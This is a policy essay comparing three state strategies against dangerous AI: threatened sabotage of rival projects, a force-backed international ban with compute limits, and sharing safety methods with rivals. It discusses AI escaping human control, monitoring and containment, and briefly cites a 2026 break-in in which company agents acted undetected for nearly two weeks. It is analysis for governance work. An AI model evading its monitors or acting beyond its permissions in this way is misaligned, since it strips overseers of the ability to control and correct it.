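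Once B has lost control of its AI, threatening B is pointless because B can no longer do what A demands. A might still attack the hardware the escaped system was running on, and B might even want A to, but that would be a rescue operation after deterrence had already failed.

The threat could also make an accident more likely. Mazarr says that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent the strike, which gives a threatened state a reason to hurry. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the possibility that several years of stable deterrence might raise the chance of misalignment, because each side would want AI systems that strongly favoured it and policed its rivals. The threat probably lowers the risk of an accident if the threatened state slows down, since it would then have more time for safety research, but raises the risk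 if the state hides its work and speeds up.

### Where to draw the line

A threat against risky AI development needs a defined threshold. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated research by thousands of AI systems as an example. He thinks such research would probably take months to produce superintelligence, and that rivals would be able to notice and disrupt it.

MIRI thinks this is about the last point at which anyone could react. If the process ran faster than expected, no one would have time to respond. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. AI systems already help with AI research, and each new model helps more. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the crucial role of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. If so, there may be no particular day on which research becomes automated.

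Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to automate research, is also a problem because a government could cross it by accident, through a company that was trying to sell a programming tool. Developers usually improve many of an AI system's abilities at once, so a model built to write better software will probably be better at AI research too. They also cannot reliably predict how good a new model will be even at a single task, and users may find ways to improve its performance after training.

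Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Courts apply vague standards such as "reasonable" conduct, and people still adjust their behaviour. Delaney argues similarly that nobody knows exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would ever shoot.

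These examples are good evidence that vague threats can deter deliberate aggression. Someone who attacks a power grid knows that it is an attack, but a developer training its next model may honestly think it is nowhere near the point at which a rival would act, particularly if it thinks the model is safe. Vague threats are therefore better suited to deterring a rival from seeking dominance than to keeping it from losing control of its AI, since a state seeking dominance at least knows that it is doing so.

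Hendrycks and Khoja add that states can clear up misunderstandings through regular talks and, if talks fail, through early acts of sabotage that show a rival it has gone too far. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that sabotage can deter without anyone knowing who did it. If B's training run fails for no clear reason, B may blame its own engineers. B has to recognise the sabotage for it to work as a message, and will then be under pressure to retaliate.

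Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular if states need inspections to tell whether anyone has crossed the line. States could avoid this problem by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in, but MIRI says this appears to be unprecedented and expects governments to resist it as blackmail.

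MIRI would prefer to move the line much further back, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that the most advanced AI requires. Outsiders could monitor these far more easily, though everyone would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja do not rule out earlier lines if automated research turns out to be too close to superintelligence. An early line also helps with control, because B can count its chips and does not have to judge how dangerous its own AI is.

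### Whether sabotage would hold a project back

Deterrence theorists distinguish threats to make an action fail from threats to make it painful. MIRI calls these *deterrence by denial* and *deterrence by punishment*. MAIM begins with denial, since the milder forms of sabotage are meant to stop the project and do no other harm. Denial is usually less likely to escalate than punishment, but it has to be reliable.

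MIRI doubts that sabotage would be enough to stop a rival's AI project. Developers watch the progress of training closely, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. MIRI also describes simulation exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. This slowed both sides, but they carried on. Abecassis had not seen even unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes halt development in an exercise, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

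Hendrycks and Khoja think AI hardware is too concentrated, and its supply chain too fragile, for a project to withstand a determined attack. They believe powerful states could block supplies for months or years. That may be right for now, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better chips and algorithms to make any such deterrence regime temporary. As developers get more from each chip, they will need fewer large sites, and a saboteur will have fewer obvious targets.

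The value of a delay depends on what the saboteur fears. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. A six-month delay to the American project could then close the gap, which would achieve most of what a saboteur with the power motive wants. For a saboteur with the control motive, a delay helps only if the rival's AI is safer when it arrives. If sabotage achieves only the modest improvement in the earlier example, where a year's delay lowers the risk from 10% to 8%, A should accept no more than two percentage points of added war risk. It should accept less if B makes up lost time by skipping tests.

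Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller raised a more basic doubt in an earlier essay. They argued that stopping a project voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, since the programme is gone either way. In the model above, this means that *c*, the cost of a ruined project, is zero. B then loses nothing by trying, and only the threat of certain failure will stop it. A real project has costs that B cannot recover, so *c* is not zero, but if *c* is small, the sabotage has to be very reliable.

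Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. It would also reveal its hostile intentions by hardening its sites and refusing to negotiate, and other states could then justify stronger measures.

The first part of this reply works only if protection costs more than it is worth. Suppose that B gains 4 if its project survives and loses 4 if sabotage ruins it, and that sabotage has a 60% chance of success. B expects to lose 0.8 by going ahead, so it holds back. If B can halve that chance to 30% by spending 1 on protection, it expects to gain 0.6 by going ahead, and the threat no longer deters it.

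In the second part, protection counts as evidence of bad intentions, but a state might harden its data centres because someone has threatened to attack them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient to deter conflict. Under MAIM, Beijing might see this hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance. Resilience would also leave outsiders with fewer ways to stop a project that really was about to escape control.

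If sabotage only delays a project, the threatening state will be tempted to add punishment. MIRI concludes that a threat strong enough to deter would probably have to extend to targets beyond the AI project, and that this would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

A state threatened with sabotage can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a cyberattack that did enough damage. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that decision by committing in advance to massive retaliation, though Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky too.

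An open attack would be even more dangerous. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might still escalate. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead, so it might mistake a conventional strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear war.

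Uncertainty about the rival's progress adds to the danger. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". False alarms would be especially likely when a government feared that a rival would lose control of its AI, because the government would be trying to judge a foreign system that even its makers might not understand.

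Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. Without a recognised escalation ladder, they argue, states would still fear one another's projects and would have fewer ways to respond short of war. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI. *Against racing to AGI* supports part of this reply, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that a race raises the risk of escalation.

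The disagreement is largely about what states would do if nobody had proposed MAIM. If they would attack each other's projects anyway, an agreed escalation ladder and remote data centres make a bad situation safer, but if they wouldn't, encouraging them to think in terms of sabotage adds a danger. Wildeford and Delaney say that governments currently regard training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and say that Mutual Assured Destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

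In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls the strikes the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. They show that a government at war will treat data centres as targets. They are much weaker evidence of whether a nuclear power would attack another in peacetime to stop an AI project, since Iran has no nuclear weapons, was already under attack and was not trying to prevent anyone from developing AI.

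Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles during the Cuban missile crisis. They think states might take such a risk again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The crisis is a precedent for the power motive, because American leaders feared what the Soviet Union might do with its missiles, not that the missiles would launch on their own.

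A shared understanding of MAIM would reduce the danger, but it would have to exist before any sabotage began. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if the key people already believe in it, and they borrow a worry from nuclear security that someone always doesn't get the message. A president who had never heard of the escalation ladder might see the first act of sabotage as the start of a war.

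### How likely the threat is to work

Delaney divides the forecast into three claims and gives a personal estimate of the probability of each. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%). The second is that, if so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60%). The third is that, if it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60%). Multiplying these gives the whole forecast a probability of about 25%.

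The figures are judgements, and small changes in them matter. The result would be 15% if each were ten percentage points lower and 39% if each were ten points higher. The separate figures are more useful than the total because they show where the fear of losing control could make a difference.

The fear that a rival's AI will escape human control strengthens the first claim. Delaney doubts that claim mainly because even a superintelligent system would struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, so China might feel safe from American domination. But nuclear weapons deter a government because it has cities to lose, and they would offer much less protection against an AI system that had escaped the government that built it.

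It could also help with the third. Delaney suggests that the United States might back down more easily if it could say it was slowing down over its own safety worries. China might offer to limit its own AI development in return, which would make an American retreat look less like surrender. A Chinese government that feared superintelligence in anyone's hands would be most inclined to make that offer.

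Fear of an accident does less to support the second claim, because a government can be very frightened of an accident and still be more frightened of a nuclear war. As Delaney defines it, this claim also requires actual attacks, so the 25% leaves out the outcome that advocates of deterrence most want, in which the United States never starts the race because it expects sabotage. Delaney considers that possibility separately. If Washington expected China to attack and the United States to have to back down, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. A hidden race would be the worst result for a government worried about control, since it would face the same danger with less chance of warning.

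## The case for a universal ban backed by force

Under MAIM, each state can keep developing AI until its rivals object. Supporters of a universal ban would stop every project, including their own country's. Their argument depends almost entirely on the fear that AI will escape human control. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone no matter who built it, a state has as much reason to stop its own laboratories as its rival's.

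Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, made this case in TIME magazine in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), a reply to an open letter that had just called for a six-month pause. He argued that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least 30 years, and that if the first attempt failed, nobody would survive to learn from it. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient.

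Yudkowsky thought that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by air strike, and nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. He later explained that he meant the allies should be ready to bomb the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he was not proposing the first use of nuclear weapons.

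Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, developed the argument in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would provide legal authority for the kind of air strike Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. Article XII invokes the right of self-defence and says that this may require pre-emptive action. Four MIRI researchers published a fuller version in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

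### What the draft agreement forbids

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and other countries would join later. No member could develop superintelligence or let anyone in its territory do so. Members would also have to prevent work that brought superintelligence materially closer, because nobody knows where the point of no return is.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that directly, so the limits depend on how much computing a developer uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they intended.

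| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Above 10²² FLOP, but below the bans | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP in total | Banned |

These limits are strict enough to forbid anyone from repeating the Chinese company DeepSeek's training of its V3 model, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not substantially retrain them. A technical body under the Council could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

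Members would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Within 120 days, each would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and house it in a monitored facility. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster of this size would therefore be a poor way to train a forbidden new model. The 16-chip threshold gives less protection against retraining an old model, since the same chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks.

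At the monitored sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun declared jobs to check that the owner had described them honestly. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would prevent training but still let the owner run finished models, because training needs much more bandwidth. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

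Members would track new chips from the factory and would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement. This looks feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Existing chips would be harder to track. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

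Counting chips would not be enough if researchers kept learning to do more with them. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, in just over four years a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP training run with one of 10²² FLOP, which would face no oversight. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, since Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware.

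### What it allows against a violator

A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer did not settle the matter, the Council could order an inspection, and the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours. If it found a violation, the Council could demand more monitoring, order the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

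Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, states would first have to try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It would have to limit harm to civilians where practical, and it could not annex territory or use the danger as a pretext for changing a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack afterwards.

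A state that left would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and others could still attack it if it then pursued superintelligence. The draft describes such attacks as pre-emptive self-defence, but many would be preventive, since the violator might be years from building superintelligence.

The procedure has a gap where it matters most, between the two leading AI powers. The Council acts only by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China. The draft does not take away an accused member's vote, so either could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and on Article XII, which lets a single state act on "credible evidence", and this last resort would look much like threatened sabotage.

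### What changes when the enforcer stops too

The similarity is incomplete. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave rivals competing under a threat of sabotage, so an attacker might be protecting its own chance of winning the race to superintelligence. A state enforcing the ban would not have that motive, because it would have given up its own bid.

A universal ban answers the charge that a state is hypocritical to attack a rival's project while continuing its own, because the ban applies to both. It also makes the state's alarm easier to believe, since few governments would shut down the most ambitious part of their own AI industry to support a bluff.

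A ban also addresses the power motive, since no country can use superintelligence to dominate others if none has it. Scher and colleagues therefore expect some support from governments that do not worry about misalignment. They also admit that the United States would give up its technological lead. That would appeal to countries that are behind, but for the United States it would be a large sacrifice, justified only by a strong fear of losing control or of a rival catching up.

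The restraint might not last. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders could have to weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that abandoned the agreement would be racing again, with less time for safety work than if it had never stopped.

### Force against a nuclear-armed violator

Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet attack on Iran, the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents for their enforcement article. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that North Korea is a less encouraging precedent. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions did not stop it.

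Yudkowsky replies that governments would behave differently if they expected to die. He argues that if the United States, Britain and China all believed a large Russian training run might kill everyone, they would have reason to bomb the data centre even if they were certain Russia would retaliate with a nuclear weapon. He says they should announce well in advance that they would do this, because he thinks unclear threats helped cause both world wars.

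Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his own plan might cause. The objection carries weight for anyone who thinks the danger is remote, but it does not refute his conditional claim about what governments should do once they are convinced of the danger. However, as with threatened sabotage, a violator that sees no danger may suspect a bluff. The threat would be most believable if a broad coalition made it against an isolated state. If China or the United States broke the agreement, the coalition would lose one of its two leaders and face a superpower.

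Governments might also have little time to respond to a violation. The draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using current AI, and Scher and colleagues recognise that a violator might therefore move quickly. Governments could then have to skip sanctions and go straight to force. Destroying the chips and the factories might give them a decade or more of warning, but it would mean giving up much more. Governments would also have to stop every attempt to build superintelligence, because on the view behind the ban, a single success would be the end of humanity. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside it.

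### If the chance of catastrophe is 5%

Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is close to certain. Scher and colleagues say the case for a ban does not depend on this, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify one. They point out that regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. That is a good argument for caution, but enforcing a ban by force risks war, which closing an unsafe reactor does not.

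Whether to wait and whether to fight are separate decisions. Suppose a good future with superintelligence is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. If building it now carries a 5% risk of extinction, doing so is worth 95. If a long delay would cut the risk to 1%, waiting is worth 99 minus whatever is lost through the delay, so waiting is better if that loss is less than 4. If the risk is 95%, building now is worth only 5. Even if waiting cut the risk only to 50%, it would be better unless the loss from delay exceeded 45.

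The harm done by delay depends on whose lives count. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* estimated that between 1.9 and 3.8 billion people would die of ageing during a 30-year ban, and argued that advanced AI might be the only way to save them. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so someone who counted only people alive today, and was confident that AI would quickly end ageing, could reasonably reject the ban. They could reasonably accept it if they also cared about future generations, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

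The case for force weakens faster. By the strike-or-wait test, a 5% risk justifies adding less than five percentage points to the chance of a ruinous war, even if the strike is certain to work. Yudkowsky would accept more because he considers extinction worse than a full nuclear exchange. If the ruinous war were half as bad as extinction, the limit would rise to ten points.

A lower risk also makes cheating more attractive. Suppose a government values a world without superintelligence at 100, winning the race at 150 and catastrophe at zero. If it could cheat undetected, cheating would be worth 142.5 at a 5% risk of catastrophe and 7.5 at a 95% risk. With these values, it would obey the ban voluntarily only if it put the risk above one in three. A lower estimate of the risk therefore means that a ban needs more enforcement, even though the smaller danger justifies less.

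Scher and colleagues see force mainly as a safeguard against governments that wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence. They hope most other governments would comply because they understood the danger. The ban therefore depends on persuading the leading powers that the risk is high, which threats cannot do.

### Exceptions for a state's own programmes

In 2023 Yudkowsky considered only one exception, for AI trained purely on problems in biology, and would have dropped it if it complicated matters. The draft also applies its training limits to governments, but it allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites. An intelligence agency's data centre, for example, might have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues think this would make the agreement easier to accept, though they admit that unequal treatment might look unfair. Lighter inspection would also leave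 each side knowing least about the places where its rival would most plausibly hide a project.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes it, the nuclear powers keep their weapons and other states get access to nuclear energy as compensation. A similar agreement that let Washington and Beijing finish their own superintelligence would not remove the danger if neither could control it. The draft agreement would instead give them the vetoes and the power to approve large training runs everywhere, while countries such as France would accept the same limits without a vote. Scher and colleagues expect access to AI chips, and pressure from the two powers, to persuade nearly every other country to join.

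### Political support in 2026

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft says that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss. It suggests that the two countries begin with smaller steps, such as promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and warning each other of major training runs.

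On 3 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a proposed ban within the United States. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they cited the break-in and noted that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing. They fear that American companies, rather than a foreign government, will lose control of AI.

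The bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Its definition of superintelligence is unusually broad, covering systems that merely match human abilities across a wide range of tasks. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The summary also proposes international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, but does not mention military force.

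Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the bill's support in Congress was unclear and that some critics regard talk of AI doom as another form of industry hype. In March, Sanders had already drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt data centre construction until Congress passed safety legislation. That bill would put more pressure on other countries because it would restrict exports of advanced chips to those without AI safety laws, as a post on the Effective Altruism Forum explains.

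A domestic ban would leave foreign projects running, and the American lead over China was only about six months in 2025. Scher and colleagues think that even if both countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years unless the two countries enforced the halt elsewhere.

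## The case for helping a rival keep control of its AI

Threatening sabotage and imposing a universal ban are both ways to stop a dangerous project. If state A worries only that state B will lose control of its AI, A could instead help B's engineers control it. If this worked, it would remove the cause of A's fear, and nobody would have to make threats or give up AI.

A has less reason to offer help the more it also fears B's power. Suppose A sees a 10% chance that B loses control of its AI, which would do A 100 units of harm, and thinks that B in full control of a powerful AI would do it 20 units of harm. A's expected harm is then 10 from loss of control and 18 from B's power, or 28 in total. If A's help halves the chance that B loses control, the total falls to 24. The help reduces A's expected harm by 4, compared with 5 if A did not fear B's power.

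Unlike sabotage, help does not risk a war, so it can leave A better off even if it does less to keep the rival's AI under control. If sabotage cuts the risk of the rival losing control by five percentage points but adds four points of war risk, A is one point better off, while help that cuts the risk by only two points leaves A two points better off. Help also weakens the case for attacking later, because less risk remains for an attack to remove.

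How much A can help depends on why B's AI might escape. Suppose that, of B's ten points of risk, three exist because A's engineers know something that B's do not, four because B is in a hurry, and three because nobody has solved the problem of controlling such an AI. Sharing A's knowledge can directly remove only the first three.

Researchers in rival countries already share some of this knowledge. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans, though most American safety research has no foreign co-author. Official help would therefore add most where companies keep their methods private, or where a warning has to reach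 another government quickly.

### What a state could share

Bucknall and colleagues check four areas of safety work for four dangers of cooperation. Cooperation might advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a back door in shared software. They judge cooperation to be easier on shared protocols and research into verifying claims about AI than on testing methods and shared infrastructure. They do not rate the benefits, so a government would have to weigh those separately.

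Incident reports are among the safest things to share because they describe what went wrong and need not explain how the system was built. They could warn B about a kind of failure it has not yet seen. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states first agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should hear about it.

Tests are riskier to share. A test for false or biased answers reveals little, but people who test for dangerous abilities try to get a system to perform as well as it can, and their techniques may improve performance for anyone who uses them. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" is a useful testing technique that also made models much better at many tasks. A test for a dangerous ability also helps anyone who wants to build that ability measure their progress. A test of cyberattack skills may reveal what the testers know about weaknesses in their own country's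 networks.

Sharing training methods with a rival could do more for control than sharing tests, because training changes how a system behaves. It could also give away more know-how that makes the rival's AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. This makes the model better behaved and also a better product.

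Monitoring and containment fall somewhere between. Developers can use separate software to watch an AI system and block suspicious actions, or run the system where it cannot reach the internet. Bucknall and colleagues think states can compare how well monitoring systems work without the risks of testing each other's models. But the exact layout of a laboratory's defences would help an intruder, so states would do better to share general standards. The same applies to protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, though a state that relies on MAIM may not want B's weights to be too secure.

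| What A shares | How it could help B keep control | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Warn of failures B has not met | Little, if they leave out attack methods |
| Tests of behaviour | Reveal problems, without fixing them | Little |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Show when B needs stronger safeguards | Ways to improve performance, and secrets about weapons or networks |
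| Monitoring and containment practice | Catch misbehaviour or limit the damage | Weak points in A's own defences |
| Training methods | Make misbehaviour less likely | Ways to make AI more useful |

Sharing computing power would be harder to justify. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international cluster of chips for safety research. Participants could share its costs, but one of them might use it to build something harmful. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that the effect of cheaper computing on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more computing power. Subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its competitors often makes AI safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm.

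RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that Washington might be safer avoiding technical cooperation and focusing on risk management and incident reporting. That would protect American secrets, but it would exclude from cooperation the training methods that could do most to prevent an accident.

### American help with nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over Soviet warheads. A *permissive action link* is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, where an allied soldier or a rogue officer might otherwise have managed to use a weapon. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could be as deadly as a deliberate one.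 In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech that he expected Soviet officials to notice.

Bucknall and colleagues say the United States shared basic lock designs with the Soviet Union. They draw on *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, to explain why this was possible. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, and the first locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The Soviet Union built its own locks, but it is hard to know how much the American disclosure contributed.

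Engineers built later American locks deep into the warhead so that a thief could not bypass them without taking the weapon apart. As a result, nobody could fully explain such a lock without explaining the weapon. Ding argues that complex safety technology is harder to transfer because written descriptions are not enough and engineers have to work together, which exposes more secrets and requires more trust.

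Russia in the 1990s shows that this trust is possible. American laboratories helped Russian ones install fences, cameras, radiation detectors and better inventories at sites that held plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Scientists on the two sides had already met in 1988, when their governments measured each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment. It helped that the equipment revealed nothing about how to design a bomb and that Russia was short of money. Russia still never gave the Americans full access to its warhead assembly plants, and it ended most of the cooperation after relations collapsed over Ukraine in 2014.

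The attempt with China was shorter. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges in the mid-1990s and held a demonstration in Beijing in 1998 of methods for securing nuclear material. The programme stopped soon after, amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen American weapons secrets. The methods were much the same as in Russia, so their simplicity was not enough to keep the programme going.

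RAND concludes that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer for its own benefit, and that earlier contact between experts can make such cooperation possible. The precedent supports starting with practices simple enough for an engineer to explain in an afternoon, such as keeping test systems off the open internet. It gives less support to sharing advanced training methods, which, like the later locks, are hard to separate from what they control.

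Nuclear locks also raised fewer difficulties than AI controls do. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but an AI system that reliably follows orders is more useful to an army. An AI system, unlike a bomb, may also try to get around its controls.

### Help that makes the rival stronger

If safety techniques make AI more useful, A may end up strengthening the country it fears. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which improves their performance and makes them easier to oversee. Other safety measures make a system slower or less capable.

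A could try to share only techniques that improve little besides control. This takes some care, because developers may present ordinary improvements as safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024) recommends that developers claim to have improved safety only if it has advanced relative to general ability. The same standard would help A decide what to share.

Some leakage may be acceptable. In the example at the start of this section, helping B reduced A's expected harm from 28 to 24. If the help also made B more powerful, the harm to A of living beside it would rise above 20, but A would still gain as long as that harm stayed below about 24. An ally could tolerate the same increase more easily because it fears domination much less to begin with.

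Leakage can even make help more effective, because B is more likely to adopt a technique that improves its products. If a technique slows B down, B may leave it unused. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. Participants competed in a simulated race where unsafe development was faster and paid better. They were not officials deciding the fate of a country, but they often chose unsafe development after being told about the danger, even in the version where the maximum risk to themselves was 90%.

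A could also offer the benefits in exchange for concessions. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing because each side would lose by breaking it. If being first is very valuable, though, the pact prevents a race only when the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large, because a close competitor may prefer to try to win the race and a distant one may have too little to offer. The United States and China may already be too close for such a pact to work.

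### Whether a safer rival would take more risk

Safety improvements can encourage people to take more risks, as when better brakes lead drivers to go faster. Robert Trager and several co-authors have studied how this *risk compensation* might work in AI. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, which is based on their work, lets users explore whether AI would become safer if researchers found a cheap way to align many AI systems and told every company and government about it. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical research alone may not be enough.

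Giving B a good safety technique could backfire. Suppose B values its future at 100. It can develop AI carefully, with a 2% risk of disaster, or quickly, with a 10% risk and an extra gain of 5. Going quickly adds 8 to B's expected loss, which is more than the extra gain of 5, so B is careful. Then A gives B a technique that halves both risks. Going quickly now adds only 4 to the expected loss, so B speeds up, and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 5%.

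A technique that cut both risks by 90% would solve the problem. B would still go quickly, but the chance of disaster would be only 1%. A technique that cut them only slightly would also help, because B would remain careful. In this example, techniques do harm if they cut the risk by more than about 38% but less than 80%. A government cannot know those limits in advance or easily measure how much a technique reduces the risk.

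This depends heavily on how large B thinks the danger is. Suppose B wrongly believes that both risks are a tenth of their true size. It already thinks going quickly is worthwhile, so it is running the full 10% risk. A technique that halves the risk then lowers it to 5%, because B was already going quickly and doesn't speed up in response. The control motive is strongest when A thinks B underestimates the danger, which is also when A has less reason to worry about risk compensation.

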